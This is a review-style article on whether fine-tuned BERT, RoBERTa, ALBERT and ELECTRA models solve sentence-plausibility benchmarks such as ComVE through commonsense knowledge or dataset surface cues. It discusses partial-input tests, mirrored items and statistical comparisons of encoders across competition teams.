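# Do Fine-Tuned BERT-Family Models Learn Commonsense or Surface Cues? Evidence from Sentence-Plausibility Benchmarks

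## Plausibility tests, BERT-family models and surface cues

In a sentence-plausibility benchmark, a model must pick or judge the sentence that fits everyday knowledge of the world. A typical item pairs "John put a turkey into a fridge" with "John put an elephant into the fridge". This pair comes from ComVE, a set of about 12,000 such items that Wang, Liang and colleagues released for a public competition (*SemEval-2020 Task 4*, 2020). People picked the right sentence 99.1% of the time, and the best competing system, which used a variant of the text encoder BERT, did so 97.0% of the time. BERT and its successors RoBERTa, ALBERT and ELECTRA reached similarly high scores on several such tests. Most of the experiments on what those scores mean were run between 2018 and 2022.

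A model could get the fridge item right because it has usable information that elephants are bigger than fridges. This is plausible, since the survey by Bhargava and Ng (2022), *Commonsense Knowledge Reasoning and Generation with Pre-trained Language Models*, reports that pretrained models can compare objects by size or weight, for example a chair and a room. But the model could also have learned from thousands of labelled pairs which words tend to appear in the wrong sentence. If people asked to write nonsense often mention elephants, then choosing the sentence without an elephant is a good rule for the test but useless outside it. The articles also differ in this pair ("a fridge", "the fridge"), and a model could exploit that difference too if it recurred across the dataset.

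Turkeys and fridges probably appear together in text far more often than elephants and fridges do, so a model might prefer the first sentence because it is more familiar, and it is hard to say whether that preference counts as knowledge or a surface cue. The right answer is also relative. *Does It Make Sense?* (2019), the pilot study for ComVE, acknowledges that a toy elephant would fit and argues only that the turkey is the more reasonable of the two.

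### Pretraining and the four models

Every model in the BERT family is an encoder, which turns a text into vectors (lists of numbers), one for each token. A token is a word or part of a word. Each layer recomputes a token's vector from the vectors of all the tokens on both sides of it, so "fridge" gets a different vector after "elephant" than after "turkey". The model learns the weights for this during pretraining, when it is trained on large amounts of raw text with tasks whose answers come from the text itself.

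*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) pretrains a model on two tasks. In masked-word prediction, the procedure selects 15% of the tokens, replaces most of them with a mask symbol, and trains the model to predict the originals. In next-sentence prediction, the model receives two stretches of text and must classify whether the second followed the first in the source text, as it does in half the examples, or was picked at random from the corpus.

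Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, kept BERT's architecture and masked-word task but trained for longer, on ten times as much text, with bigger batches and a new choice of masked words each time a passage was repeated. They dropped next-sentence prediction because models trained without it did as well or slightly better. Some task papers report this incorrectly. For example, Dash, Routray and colleagues (2020), in *CS-NET at SemEval-2020 Task 4*, write that RoBERTa keeps next-sentence prediction and adds the task of telling whether two sentences come from the same document. They may have misread the passage where Liu and colleagues describe BERT's own procedure in those terms.

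*ALBERT* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2019) shares one set of weights across all layers, which shrinks the large configuration about eighteenfold. It also replaces next-sentence prediction with sentence-order prediction, where the model sees two consecutive segments and must tell whether they are in the original order. The paper made this change because a random segment from another document usually has another topic, so a model can pass the next-sentence task by matching topics, without understanding how one sentence leads to the next. In the paper's comparison, a model pretrained on next-sentence prediction scored 90.5% on that task but 52.0% on sentence order, which is about chance.

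Clark, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *ELECTRA*, trained a small generator to fill masked positions with plausible words, and trained the main model to decide whether each token was original or replaced. They discarded the generator after pretraining. Because the main model learns from all tokens rather than only the masked 15%, its large version matched RoBERTa with less than a quarter of the computation. This task looks the most like a plausibility test of the four pretraining methods, since the fridge item also requires something close to spotting the word that does not belong.

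| Model | Pretraining tasks | Text | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | masked words, next sentence | 3.3 billion words (16GB) | 110M (base), 340M (large) |
| RoBERTa | masked words | over 160GB | 355M (large) |
| ALBERT | masked words, sentence order | BERT's 16GB, more for the best models | 12M (base) to 235M (xxlarge) |
| ELECTRA | replaced tokens | BERT's text (base), about 33 billion tokens (large) | 110M (base), 335M (large) |

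The models differ in several ways, so we cannot determine from a higher benchmark score alone which difference caused the improvement.

### Fine-tuning and the three sets

Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on the labelled examples of one task. In BERT, every input begins with a special classification token, CLS, which has no meaning of its own, and its final vector serves as a summary of the whole input. Devlin and colleagues warn that this vector is not a meaningful sentence representation before fine-tuning. A small new output layer multiplies the CLS vector by a list of weights to give a score. With scores $s_1$ and $s_2$ for two candidates, the model's probability for the first is

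$$p_1 = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2}}$$

and training adjusts all the weights, the encoder's included, to raise the probability of the labelled answer. (Some systems score each candidate separately, others read both in one input.) In a base-size BERT the new scoring layer has 768 weights, against 110 million in the encoder. So a fine-tuned model owes most of its abilities to pretraining, but a few thousand labelled examples decide which of them it uses. Nothing in the procedure favours knowledge of sizes over a habit of avoiding elephants, if both lower the training error.

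Researchers split the labelled items into training, development and test sets. ComVE has 10,000 items for training, 997 for development and 1,000 for testing. Researchers fit the model's weights on the training set and use the development set to choose settings, and often to choose among runs. Devlin and colleagues found BERT-large unstable on small datasets, so they restarted it several times and kept the run with the best development score. Development scores for models chosen this way tend to be slightly too high. The test set is used for the final measurement, but the same writers normally produce all three sets under the same instructions, so any habit those writers have will appear in all three.

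### Surface cues and shortcuts

A surface cue is a feature of the wording that predicts the right answer in a dataset without the knowledge the test is meant to measure. A shortcut is a decision rule, learned in training, that relies on such cues. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as rules that work on test data drawn from the same distribution as the training data but fail on data drawn from a different one. In their toy example, a network learns to tell stars from moons using pictures in which the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons are in the other two corners. The network scores well on new pictures with the same layout but does no better than guessing when the shapes move, because it learned their positions. Test pictures with the same layout cannot distinguish this network from one that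 recognises shapes.

Finding a surface cue in a dataset does not establish that a model trained on it uses that cue as a shortcut. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) provide evidence of this in *UNMASK*, using MNLI, a large dataset in which a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They collected word patterns with a reliable statistical link to one of the labels, edited each pattern out of real examples while preserving the meaning, and checked whether the fine-tuned model's probability for that label fell. BERT depended on nine of ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. On a sentiment task, neither the correlations in the data nor the method's search led to any pattern that the model used.

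In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) proposed three measures for single words. A word's applicability is the number of items in which it occurs in only one candidate. Its productivity is the share of those items in which that candidate is the right answer. Its coverage is its applicability divided by the total number of items.

Take ten two-candidate items and the word "not". Suppose it occurs only in the right candidate in items 1 to 4, only in the wrong candidate in items 5 and 6, in both candidates in item 7, and nowhere in items 8 to 10. Its applicability is 6, its productivity 4/6 or 67%, and its coverage 6/10 or 60%. A model that always picks the candidate with "not", and guesses when the word cannot decide, will get 4 items right plus about half of the remaining 4, so 6 out of 10. In general, for two candidates, such a rule earns

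$$\text{accuracy} = \text{coverage} \times \text{productivity} + \frac{1 - \text{coverage}}{2}$$

A word with a productivity of 50% is no use to the model. A productivity well below 50% is as useful as one well above it, because the model can learn to avoid the word, as in the elephant case. A very productive word with tiny coverage barely changes the total.

### BERT on argument comprehension

Niven and Kao devised the measures to explain a result they did not believe. Habernal and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017). Each item gives a claim, a reason, and two candidate warrants. A warrant is the unstated world knowledge that justifies the step from reason to claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct warrant is that other search engines don't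 redirect to Google, and the incorrect one is that they all do, which would make the same reason support the opposite claim.

The task looked safe from word-matching. In the 2017 experiments a simple language model was close to random on the test set, and its creators concluded that looking at the words and phrases alone could not solve it. In the 2018 competition all but one system failed to pass 60%. Then a fine-tuned large BERT reached 77%, with untrained people at 79.8%. The 77% is the best of 20 runs. The median was 71.2%, and five runs failed to train at all, which is not surprising with only 1,210 training items. (People with some training in the task scored 90.9%.)

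Niven and Kao first counted words and found that "not" had a productivity of 61% and a coverage of 64% across the whole dataset, which gives about 57% accuracy by the formula above. On the test set alone, the figures were 52% and 77%, which give under 52% accuracy. So "not", the cue that most retellings mention, cannot by itself explain BERT's score. Niven and Kao also found other productive words, such as "is", "do" and "are", and word pairs like "will not". They noted that BERT relied on "not" less than simpler models did, apparently because it had found subtler combinations.

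Niven and Kao next ran a partial-input test, training and testing BERT on the warrants with the claim and reason removed. Nobody can tell which warrant fits an argument they haven't seen, yet BERT still reached 71% in its best run and a median of 67.5%. Adding back the reason raised the best run by four points, and adding back the claim raised it by two. Niven and Kao add these gains to the 71% to account for the entire 77%. That sum is unreliable because it combines the best runs of separate experiments, and the medians with the reason or the claim restored are lower than with warrants alone. The medians of 71.2% with the full input and 67.5% with only the warrants are enough to show that BERT did nearly as well without seeing the argument.

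Niven and Kao then rebuilt the test set by adding a mirrored instance of every item, with the claim negated. Because the wrong warrant supports the opposite claim, negating the claim makes it the right one. Each warrant is therefore right once and wrong once, and every word in the warrants, not only "not", has a productivity of exactly 50%. BERT, trained on the original data, averaged 50.4% on the new test set and never exceeded 53.3%. The spread between runs fell from nine percentage points to one, which also suggests that BERT was not using the claim. A model that doesn't use the claim picks the same warrant in both instances and gets exactly one right, so its score hardly varies.

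Niven and Kao conclude that "BERT has learned nothing about argument comprehension". That seems right for the model they fine-tuned. Their result is weaker evidence about what BERT could learn from other data, since little in the original training set required it to use the claim. BERT did score above chance when they trained it on mirrored data, though they attribute this to word combinations across claims and warrants. *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) tested models on the balanced items without fine-tuning. Large BERT scored 51.7%, while large RoBERTa scored 59.9%, which is low but above chance.

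In *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived* (The Gradient, 2019), Benjamin Heinzerling compared BERT to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its handler's involuntary signals. He argued that researchers should assume a high-scoring model has learned nothing useful until someone shows otherwise. That is a sensible default for a single dataset, but results from one small, badly skewed benchmark cannot show whether models have learned anything useful from the others.

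### What each answer predicts

Removing a necessary part of the question can test whether a fine-tuned model relies on knowledge or surface cues. A model that relies on knowledge should then score near chance, while one that relies on cues in the remaining text should keep much of its score, as BERT did when given only the warrants. The test works only if the removed part is needed to answer the question. In ComVE, a person can judge "John put an elephant into the fridge" without seeing the other sentence, so a high score on single sentences could come from either knowledge or cues.

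Mirrored instances distinguish commonsense knowledge from reliance on surface cues more clearly, especially when scored by pair accuracy, the share of matched pairs in which the model gets both members right. A model with the relevant knowledge should get most pairs right, while random guessing would get 25%. A model that always relies on the same word cues scores close to zero, even though its ordinary accuracy is 50%.

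A model that has commonsense knowledge should also give the same judgment when a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning. It should perform well on another benchmark about the same everyday facts, where different writers will have left different cues. It should show some of this knowledge before fine-tuning, because a model that has never seen a dataset's labels cannot have learned which words mark the wrong answers.

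A model can rely on both commonsense and surface cues. For example, it may have learned facts about fridges and also learned to associate the word "elephant" with implausible sentences. Balancing the cues should then reduce its margin over chance but not eliminate it. Scores may also drop because the new items are harder or more oddly worded. The best way to check for this is to give both versions of the test to people and see whether their scores drop too.

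## ComVE: how its statement pairs were written and which cues they contain

ComVE (Commonsense Validation and Explanation) is the dataset of Task 4 at SemEval-2020, part of a yearly series of competitions in language processing. Its 11,997 items are used in three subtasks. In subtask A, a system receives two similar statements and must pick the one that does not make sense. In subtask B, it receives only the nonsensical statement and must choose which of three reasons explains what is wrong with it. For "John put an elephant into the fridge", the candidate reasons are that an elephant is much bigger than a fridge, that elephants and fridges are both usually white, and that an elephant cannot eat a fridge. In subtask C, the system must write the reason itself.

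Subtask A is the plausibility test. Subtask B comes from the same items but has much stronger known cues, so evidence about one subtask does not apply to the other.

### How the workers wrote the items

Wang and colleagues hired writers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. For each item, one worker wrote both statements, the correct reason and the two wrong reasons. This removes some cues, because a worker who likes long sentences or the word "people" will probably use them in both statements. It cannot remove cues that come from inventing nonsense, such as a tendency to mention elephants in the nonsensical statements.

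The organisers gave the workers six rules. One told them to stick to everyday knowledge that any literate person has. Four concerned the reasons. The wrong reasons should reuse the important words of the nonsensical statement, stay close to its topic and make sense in themselves, and all three reasons should relate only to that statement. The organisers wanted to avoid a problem with the Story Cloze Test, in which a model picks the right ending for a four-sentence story. Models had scored well on it by looking at the endings alone. The organisers' own fridge example breaks the rule that wrong reasons should make sense, since elephants are not usually white. Only the remaining rule was aimed at cues in the statement pairs. It asked for two statements of about the same length and three reasons of similar length, and the organisers dropped items that broke it.

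The organisers also checked items by hand, rejected poor ones or sent them back for rewriting, and removed workers who wrote too many poor items. They accepted about 30% of submissions, which shows that they were strict but not how many cues they caught, because they describe the rejected items only as low in quality. They checked the development and test items more strictly than the training items, which removed some longer and more confusing items from those two sets.

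Workers short of ideas could read sentences from Open Mind Common Sense (OMCS), a collection of everyday facts written by volunteers. The organisers also mention ConceptNet, a graph that links concepts by relations such as "used for" and draws partly on OMCS. For example, "restaurants provide food" and "hospitals provide medical care" could give a worker the idea of sending someone to a restaurant for treatment after a car crash.

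### What the organisers counted

The organisers put the correct answers in random positions, so position is not a cue. They then compared sentence lengths, common words and repeats. The average lengths, in words, were:

| Sentence type | Training | Development | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements that make sense | 7.67 | 7.12 | 7.25 |
| Statements that do not | 7.69 | 7.16 | 7.36 |
| Correct reasons | 8.13 | 7.96 | 8.09 |
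| Wrong reasons | 7.80 | 7.14 | 7.29 |

Wang and colleagues report length differences of 1% or less for the statements. The difference in the test set is 1.5%, but that is a tenth of a word and could hardly help a model. Correct reasons are longer than wrong ones by about 4% in the training set and 11% in the other two sets.

In subtask A, the most common words also appear nearly equally often in sensible and nonsensical statements. After removing uninformative words such as "the" and "is", the organisers listed the five most frequent words in each type of sentence. One of the larger gaps is for "his" in the development and test sets, where it is about 12% more frequent in sensible statements, but a model that always preferred the statement with "his" would beat guessing by less than half a percentage point. The 2019 pilot study, *Does It Make Sense?*, had similarly counted negative words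 among the words that differ between the two statements in each of its 2,021 items. It found 53 in the nonsensical statements and 55 in the sensible ones.

These counts rule out a few obvious cues, but less common words can also be cues. "Elephant" would not be among the five most frequent words even if nine out of ten of its occurrences were in nonsensical statements. A few hundred such words, each predicting the answer to a handful of items, could together provide a useful shortcut. The organisers did not measure productivity for individual words or examine word pairs.

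In the training set for subtask B, "not" is about three times as frequent in correct reasons as in wrong ones. In the development and test sets, it is about 40% more frequent in correct reasons. The organisers cite Niven and Kao and suspect that negative words made the subtask easier.

Of the 1,997 development and test items, 12 (0.6%) have a nonsensical statement that also appears in the training set, and 36 (1.8%) have a correct reason that appears there. Memorising exact statements could therefore account for very little of the score on subtask A.

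### Subtask B without the statement

Other researchers have since run the partial-input test on subtask B. In *Learning to Learn to be Right for the Right Reasons*, Kavumba, Heinzerling and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned RoBERTa on the three reasons alone, without the statement they were meant to explain. RoBERTa-base scored 82.1% and RoBERTa-large 85.4%, where guessing would give 33.3%. In *None the wiser?*, Kavumba, Brassard and colleagues (2021) got 87.8% from BERT and 85.7% from ALBERT in the same way. They also trained a simple classifier that ignores word order to label single reasons as correct or wrong. Its accuracy was 89.5%, where always answering "wrong" would give 66.7%.

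"Not" explains only part of this. In the training set, *Learning to Learn to be Right for the Right Reasons* gives it a productivity of 72% and a coverage of 47%. With three candidates, a rule that picks the reason with "not" and otherwise guesses would earn about

$$0.47 \times 0.72 + \frac{1 - 0.47}{3} \approx 0.52$$

or 52%. The paper names "to" as the next most productive word, but its productivity is 35%, which is barely better than guessing among three. The models must therefore have combined many weaker cues to get above 80%.

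(The coverage figure also exposes a probable slip in the organisers' word counts. They give the rate of "not" in correct reasons as 4.5 per thousand words. At that rate, only about 6% of items could contain the word in any of their reasons, far short of 47%. The rates are probably per hundred words, which leaves the ratios unchanged.)

The word "not" unsurprisingly marks the correct reason, since explaining why something is nonsense usually means denying something, such as that apples can be drunk or that trees can run. This cue comes from the form of the question as much as from careless writing. Both partial-input studies tested on 2,021 items, the same number as in the pilot set. If these are the pilot items, seven annotators wrote them rather than the crowdworkers, and the same cues appear in both groups' writing. Length can't have helped much in that case, because the pilot's correct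 reasons are slightly shorter than its wrong ones.

The models did use the statement when they had it. Kavumba, Heinzerling and colleagues separated the 1,572 items that RoBERTa-base solved without the statement in all three runs from the 449 that it did not. Given the full input, RoBERTa-large scored 98.0% on the first group and 79.1% on the second. RoBERTa-base scored 62.1% on the second group with the full input, compared with about 19% without the statement, if its overall 82.1% without the statement is the average of the same three runs. A model that relied only on cues could not have done so well on these 449 items. The cues still inflate scores on subtask B, so a fair baseline is nearer 85% than the 33% expected by chance.

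### The leaderboard and the human scores

Thirty-nine teams submitted results for subtask A and 27 for subtask B. Most of the leading systems fine-tuned a BERT-family model.

| | Subtask A | Subtask B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Best system | 97.0% | 95.0% |
| Median system | 89.1% | 84.6% |
| Guessing | 50.0% | 33.3% |

The lowest score on subtask A was 21.6%. Random guessing between two choices would score about 50%, so the team had probably reversed its labels.

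Wang and colleagues took the human scores from the trial set, whereas the systems answered 1,000 test items. *CS-NLP team at SemEval-2020 Task 4* (2020) reports that the trial set has 2,021 pairs, the same number as the pilot. In the pilot, at least three people answered each item, and the researchers rewrote or discarded any item that more than half of them got wrong. An average human score taken after that step is bound to be high. Nobody has reported how people do on the test items.

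Some of those test items are faulty. In *task A test set*, a post on the competition's forum, TMLab (2020) asked what was against common sense in the pair "he was flying to Hawaii" and "he was swimming in Hawaii". The statements in another pair, "A mouse is an input device" and "waiting in line is for patient people", are not similar, and both make sense. An organiser replied that there might be a few errors and promised to revise a later version. In *ECNU-SenseMaker at SemEval-2020 Task 4*, Zhao, Tao and colleagues (2020) found more doubtful pairs among their system's mistakes, including "Humans wrote the bible about god" and "God lives physically on earth", where the answer depends on the reader's beliefs.

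The best system scored 97.0%, missing 30 test items, while people, at 99.1%, would miss nine. A dozen faulty pairs would account for more than half of that difference, so the gap is weak evidence that models lag behind people. The order of the top systems is also uncertain, because the first five scored between 96.0% and 97.0% and each score has a margin of error of about one point either way.

### Why the scores were so high

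Wang and colleagues conclude that large pretrained models "do contain commonsense knowledge". Of the six explanations they offer for the high scores on subtasks A and B, only one is about knowledge, namely that pretraining on billions of words helps models acquire it. Their main evidence is that the team Solomon scored 96.0% and 94.0% on the two subtasks with a fine-tuned RoBERTa and no other resources. But we cannot tell from this result alone whether the model used knowledge or cues, since it also learned from the 10,000 training items.

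Another explanation is that subtask A is easy by design. A model only has to pick the less plausible of two statements, without deciding whether either is plausible enough to accept, so a weak preference for the correct answer scores the same as a confident one. The organisers suggest making the task harder by asking models to judge each statement alone.

They attribute the scores on subtask B to flaws in length and word choice, and the partial-input results support this explanation. Those flaws do not explain the scores on subtask A.

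The organisers also note that tens of items repeat the patterns "put XXX into YYY" or "XXX is bigger than YYY". As a separate explanation, they say that hundreds of workers were likely to think of the same kind of fact, such as one thing being bigger, shorter or quicker than another. Tawalbeh and AL-Smadi (2020), who translated the dataset into Arabic, print one such pair in *Is this sentence valid?*: "the earth is smaller than the sun" and "the earth is smaller than the moon". A pattern that both statements share cannot show which is wrong, but it indicates what the item is about, and with enough examples a model could learn which nouns usually go on the wrong side of the comparison. Tens of items in nearly 12,000 are too few to matter much by themselves, though the organisers did not count how many items use similar kinds of facts.

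The last explanation is the overlap with OMCS. Workers drew ideas from it, and the organisers write that the top three systems also used it. By the teams' own descriptions, however, the first two used ConceptNet and only the third used OMCS directly. The organisers concede elsewhere that the high scores may indicate some leakage from both OMCS and ConceptNet. Zhao and colleagues, whose system came second on subtask A and first on subtask B, turned ConceptNet relations into sentences for extra training and remarked that these sentences had a similar distribution to the ComVE text.

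The leakage seems to have had a small effect on the scores. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments on the subtask A test set, RoBERTa-large alone scored 94.5%, and adding two components that draw on ConceptNet raised this to 95.9%. Their best result, 96.7%, came from combining three models without either component. Solomon's 96.0% also suggests a small effect. Leakage also differs from a surface cue. OMCS contains facts, not ComVE's labels, so a model that learned from it that hospitals provide medical care has learned something true. The concern is that the test then covers facts the model has recently seen and overstates how much it knows about everything else.

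Later results support the view that subtask A is easy for a well-pretrained model. *Counterfactual Samples Constructing and Training for Commonsense Statements Estimation* (2024) reports 98.4% for Flan-T5, a larger model trained on many language tasks that did not include ComVE, and 95.0% for GPT-4. In *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025), four models with seven or eight billion parameters scored between 90.8% and 96.7% on the test set from instructions alone. These models did not need ComVE's training set to learn which words mark nonsense, although the dataset has been public since 2020 and may have been in their pretraining text. The scores do not show what a fine-tuned BERT or RoBERTa learned from that training set.

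In the same 2025 paper, inserting an adjective or adverb into one of the statements changed between 2% and 6% of the models' answers. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, found that 1.4% of answers changed for the much larger Qwen2.5-72B. The ideal figure is slightly above zero, because an adjective can change the correct answer, as "toy" does before "elephant".

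### How to test subtask A for cues

Nobody appears to have published an analysis of the cues in subtask A beyond the counts in the pilot and the task paper. The partial-input test that revealed the cues in subtask B does not work for subtask A, because there is no premise to remove and a person can judge either statement alone.

Counting words would be a simple first check for such cues. *Statistically Profiling Biases in Natural Language Reasoning Datasets and Models* (2021) describes ICQ, a tool that searches any multiple-choice dataset for them and tests whether models exploit them, without requiring new test items. Applied to subtask A, it could show whether words like "elephant" appear more often in sensible or nonsensical statements.

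Shuffling the words of each statement in both training and testing would measure how well a model does without word order. A high score would be hard to interpret, because even a person can guess that something is wrong with "fridge elephant John the put into an". The test is more informative for pairs that use almost the same words in a different order, such as "I read stars" and "Stars read me". If a model scores well above chance on these pairs after shuffling, it must be using the small differences in wording.

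A closer substitute for the partial-input test is to keep only the words that differ. The fridge item then becomes "a turkey" against "an elephant", and nobody can tell which is nonsense without knowing what John did with it. If a model trained and tested on such fragments scored well above 50%, the differing words would contain cues. A model could still solve a few fragments by common sense, because some phrases are absurd in any sentence, so researchers should test people on the fragments too. They would also have to leave out pairs that share almost no words, like the one about the mouse and the queue.

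Both of these tests look for cues in the data. To find out whether a model trained on the original items relies on them, researchers could write mirrored pairs, as *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* did for another benchmark, COPA. For ComVE, the mirrored pair should keep the words that differ and change the rest so that the other statement becomes the nonsensical one:

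| | Turkey statement | Elephant statement | Nonsensical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | John put a turkey into the fridge. | John put an elephant into the fridge. | elephant |
| Mirrored | A turkey is bigger than a fridge. | An elephant is bigger than a fridge. | turkey |

A model that always rejects the elephant gets the first pair right and the second wrong. So does a model that prefers "turkey" near "fridge" because the two words often occur together. A model that can use the sizes of the three things should get both right. Keeping the fridge in the mirrored pair matters because, if the new pair were about riding an elephant or a turkey through a forest, a model could solve both pairs from familiar word combinations.

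## BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA compared on ComVE

Nobody appears to have published tests of this kind for subtask A. The available evidence is accuracy scores from the 2020 competition, where several teams fine-tuned more than one BERT-family model on the same 10,000 items. If one encoder reliably beats another after the same fine-tuning, the labels alone cannot explain the difference, so it must come from the encoder's size or pretraining. But we can't tell from accuracy whether the better encoder knows more about everyday objects or just learns surface cues faster, such as the word "elephant" appearing mostly in implausible sentences.

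### CS-NET's five encoders

Dash and colleagues, who competed as CS-NET, compared five encoders on the development set. They used each one in a siamese model, which scores the statements separately with the same encoder and then compares the scores. The counts of missed items below are calculated from their percentages.

| Encoder | Parameters | Subtask A | Items missed in A, of 997 | Subtask B |
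|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT-base | 12M | 87.6% | 124 | 85.7% |
| BERT-base | 110M | 88.6% | 114 | 84.3% |
| RoBERTa-base | 125M | 90.7% | 93 | 87.5% |
| ELECTRA-base | 110M | 93.6% | 64 | 87.7% |
| RoBERTa-large | 355M | 95.2% | 48 | not reported |

Their entry for subtask A was RoBERTa-large, which scored 94.8% on the test set. They give no test scores for the other encoders, so ELECTRA's strong result comes only from the development set.

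The 997 items are a sample of what the workers could have written, and another sample would have given somewhat different scores. For a model with true accuracy $p$ tested on $n$ items, the standard error of the score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $p = 0.88$ and $n = 997$, the standard error is 1.03 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is about twice that, so a score near 88% is uncertain by about 2 points either way. At ELECTRA's 93.6%, the margin is about 1.5 points.

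All the models answered the same items, so a comparison of two models depends only on the items that one solved and the other missed. Suppose the better model alone solved $b$ items and the worse model alone solved $c$. If the two were really equally good, each of these items would be a coin toss, and

$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}}$$

would fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time. Dash and colleagues do not report $b$ and $c$. But the difference $b - c$ follows from the table, and $b + c$ cannot be larger than the total number of errors the two models made.

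ELECTRA-base missed 29 fewer items than RoBERTa-base. The two made 157 errors in total, so $z$ is at least $29/\sqrt{157}$, or 2.3, and any errors they share would make it larger. Sampling error is therefore unlikely to explain ELECTRA's lead. BERT-base missed only 10 fewer items than ALBERT-base. For that gap, $z$ would reach 1.96 only if the two models shared at least 106 errors, and BERT made just 114, so the gap is almost certainly noise. The gaps between BERT-base and RoBERTa-base (21 items) and between ELECTRA-base and RoBERTa-large (16 items) may or may not be significant, depending on how many errors the models share.

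This calculation ignores variation between training runs, and ELECTRA may have had a lucky one. Dash and colleagues report a single score for each encoder, with no repeat runs, and they chose their training settings by a grid search on the same development set.

The encoders also differ in size and pretraining text. The cleanest comparison is between ELECTRA-base and BERT-base, which are the same size and were pretrained on the same text. ELECTRA-base scores 5 points higher. It also scores higher than RoBERTa-base, which was pretrained on ten times as much text.

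On subtask B, most of these differences shrink. ELECTRA leads RoBERTa-base by about two items rather than 29, and BERT falls below ALBERT. When Dash and colleagues gave the output layer the average of all the token vectors instead of the CLS vector, RoBERTa-base's score rose from 87.5% to 89.7%. This small change raised the score more than replacing ALBERT with ELECTRA did. The cues in subtask B may have narrowed the differences, since RoBERTa-base can score about 82% from the reasons alone.

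### Does the ranking hold across teams?

Four other entries give separate scores for several encoders. Three joined the two statements into one input (Jon, Fajcik and colleagues, 2020, *BUT-FIT at SemEval-2020 Task 4*; Liu, 2020, *QiaoNing at SemEval-2020 Task 4*; Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2020, *LMVE at SemEval-2020 Task 4*). The fourth, *JUSTers at SemEval-2020 Task 4* (Fadel, Al-Ayyoub and Cambria, 2020), trained its models to label single statements as right or wrong, then rejected the statement in each pair that they rated less likely to be right.

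| Team | Set | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large | ALBERT-xxlarge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dash and colleagues (CS-NET) | dev | 88.6 | – | 90.7 | 95.2 | – |
| Fadel and colleagues (JUSTers) | test | 87.3 | 89.4 | 89.3 | 93.0 | 86.6 |
| Jon and colleagues (BUT-FIT) | test | 81.2 | – | 85.9 | 91.7 | 95.4 |
| Liu (QiaoNing) | test | 83.1 | 90.1 | 87.4 | 93.5 | 95.3 |
| Liu and colleagues (LMVE) | dev | 88.6 | 86.6 | – | 93.6 | 95.7 |

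RoBERTa beats a BERT of the same size in all seven comparisons, by 2 to 7 points. The advantage is probably real, because the teams used different input formats and settings, and random variation in training would not favour RoBERTa every time. However, the comparisons are not fully independent, because the teams tested on the same two sets of items.

BERT-base's accuracy ranges from 81.2% to 88.6% across teams, a wider spread than the gap between any two base-size encoders in CS-NET's comparison. Scores for different models therefore cannot be compared when they come from different teams.

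ALBERT-xxlarge beats RoBERTa-large in three of the four entries that tried both. In the fourth, by Fadel and colleagues, it scored 86.6%, below RoBERTa-base. The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, may well be the cause. Fadel and colleagues used the same rate for every encoder on subtask A, twice the one that Liu, Guo and colleagues used. On subtask B they cut it to a quarter for RoBERTa-large. If so, the unsuitable rate lowered ALBERT's score by about nine points, a larger difference than most choices of encoder could make. Their separate treatment of the statements is probably not the reason, because when Liu, Guo and colleagues switched their own ALBERT-xxlarge to separate inputs, it lost only 0.8 points on the development set.

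None of these four teams tested ELECTRA. The only other comparison that includes it is in *Autoencoding Language Model Based Ensemble Learning for Commonsense Validation and Explanation* (Ngo, Tu and Ngo, 2022). Their system, ALMEn, combines siamese versions of RoBERTa, ELECTRA and DeBERTa, a newer encoder that represents a word's content and position with separate vectors. On the subtask A test set, DeBERTa scored 96.7%, RoBERTa 95.9% and ELECTRA 92.6%. ELECTRA was 3.3 points behind RoBERTa even though this was ELECTRA-large, which should have done better than CS-NET's base version.

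The ELECTRA result in ALMEn is doubtful too. Ngo and colleagues started from a copy of ELECTRA that others had already fine-tuned on several sentence-inference datasets, whereas they trained the other encoders on only one before ComVE. They also count 93 test items that ELECTRA alone missed, but its score of 92.6% on 1,000 items allows only 74 errors. Either figure would put ELECTRA last. Since one team places it clearly above RoBERTa and another clearly below, we cannot say where ELECTRA ranks.

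### Size and pretraining

The best evidence on model size comes from Liu, Guo and colleagues, who tested four versions of ALBERT in the same system. Accuracy on subtask A rose from 86.6% for the base version to 88.0% for large, 92.0% for xlarge and 95.7% for xxlarge. RoBERTa-large scored 3.7 to 6.1 points higher than RoBERTa-base in the four entries that tried both. Results for BERT were less consistent. Its large version scored 7 points higher than the base version in Liu's experiments but 2 points lower in those of Liu, Guo and colleagues, perhaps because of the instability that BERT's developers had reported on small datasets.

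Parameter counts are a poor measure of model size here. ALBERT-base has a ninth of BERT-base's parameters yet scores within about two points of it, and ALBERT-xxlarge usually beats RoBERTa-large with a third fewer parameters. ALBERT reuses the same weights in every layer, so it has few parameters for the amount of computation it does. Fadel and colleagues report that one pass through the training data took about 4 minutes for either base model, 14 for RoBERTa-large and 70 for ALBERT-xxlarge. Encoders that do more computation nearly always score higher, and much of the apparent difference between ALBERT and RoBERTa is a difference in how much computation they do.

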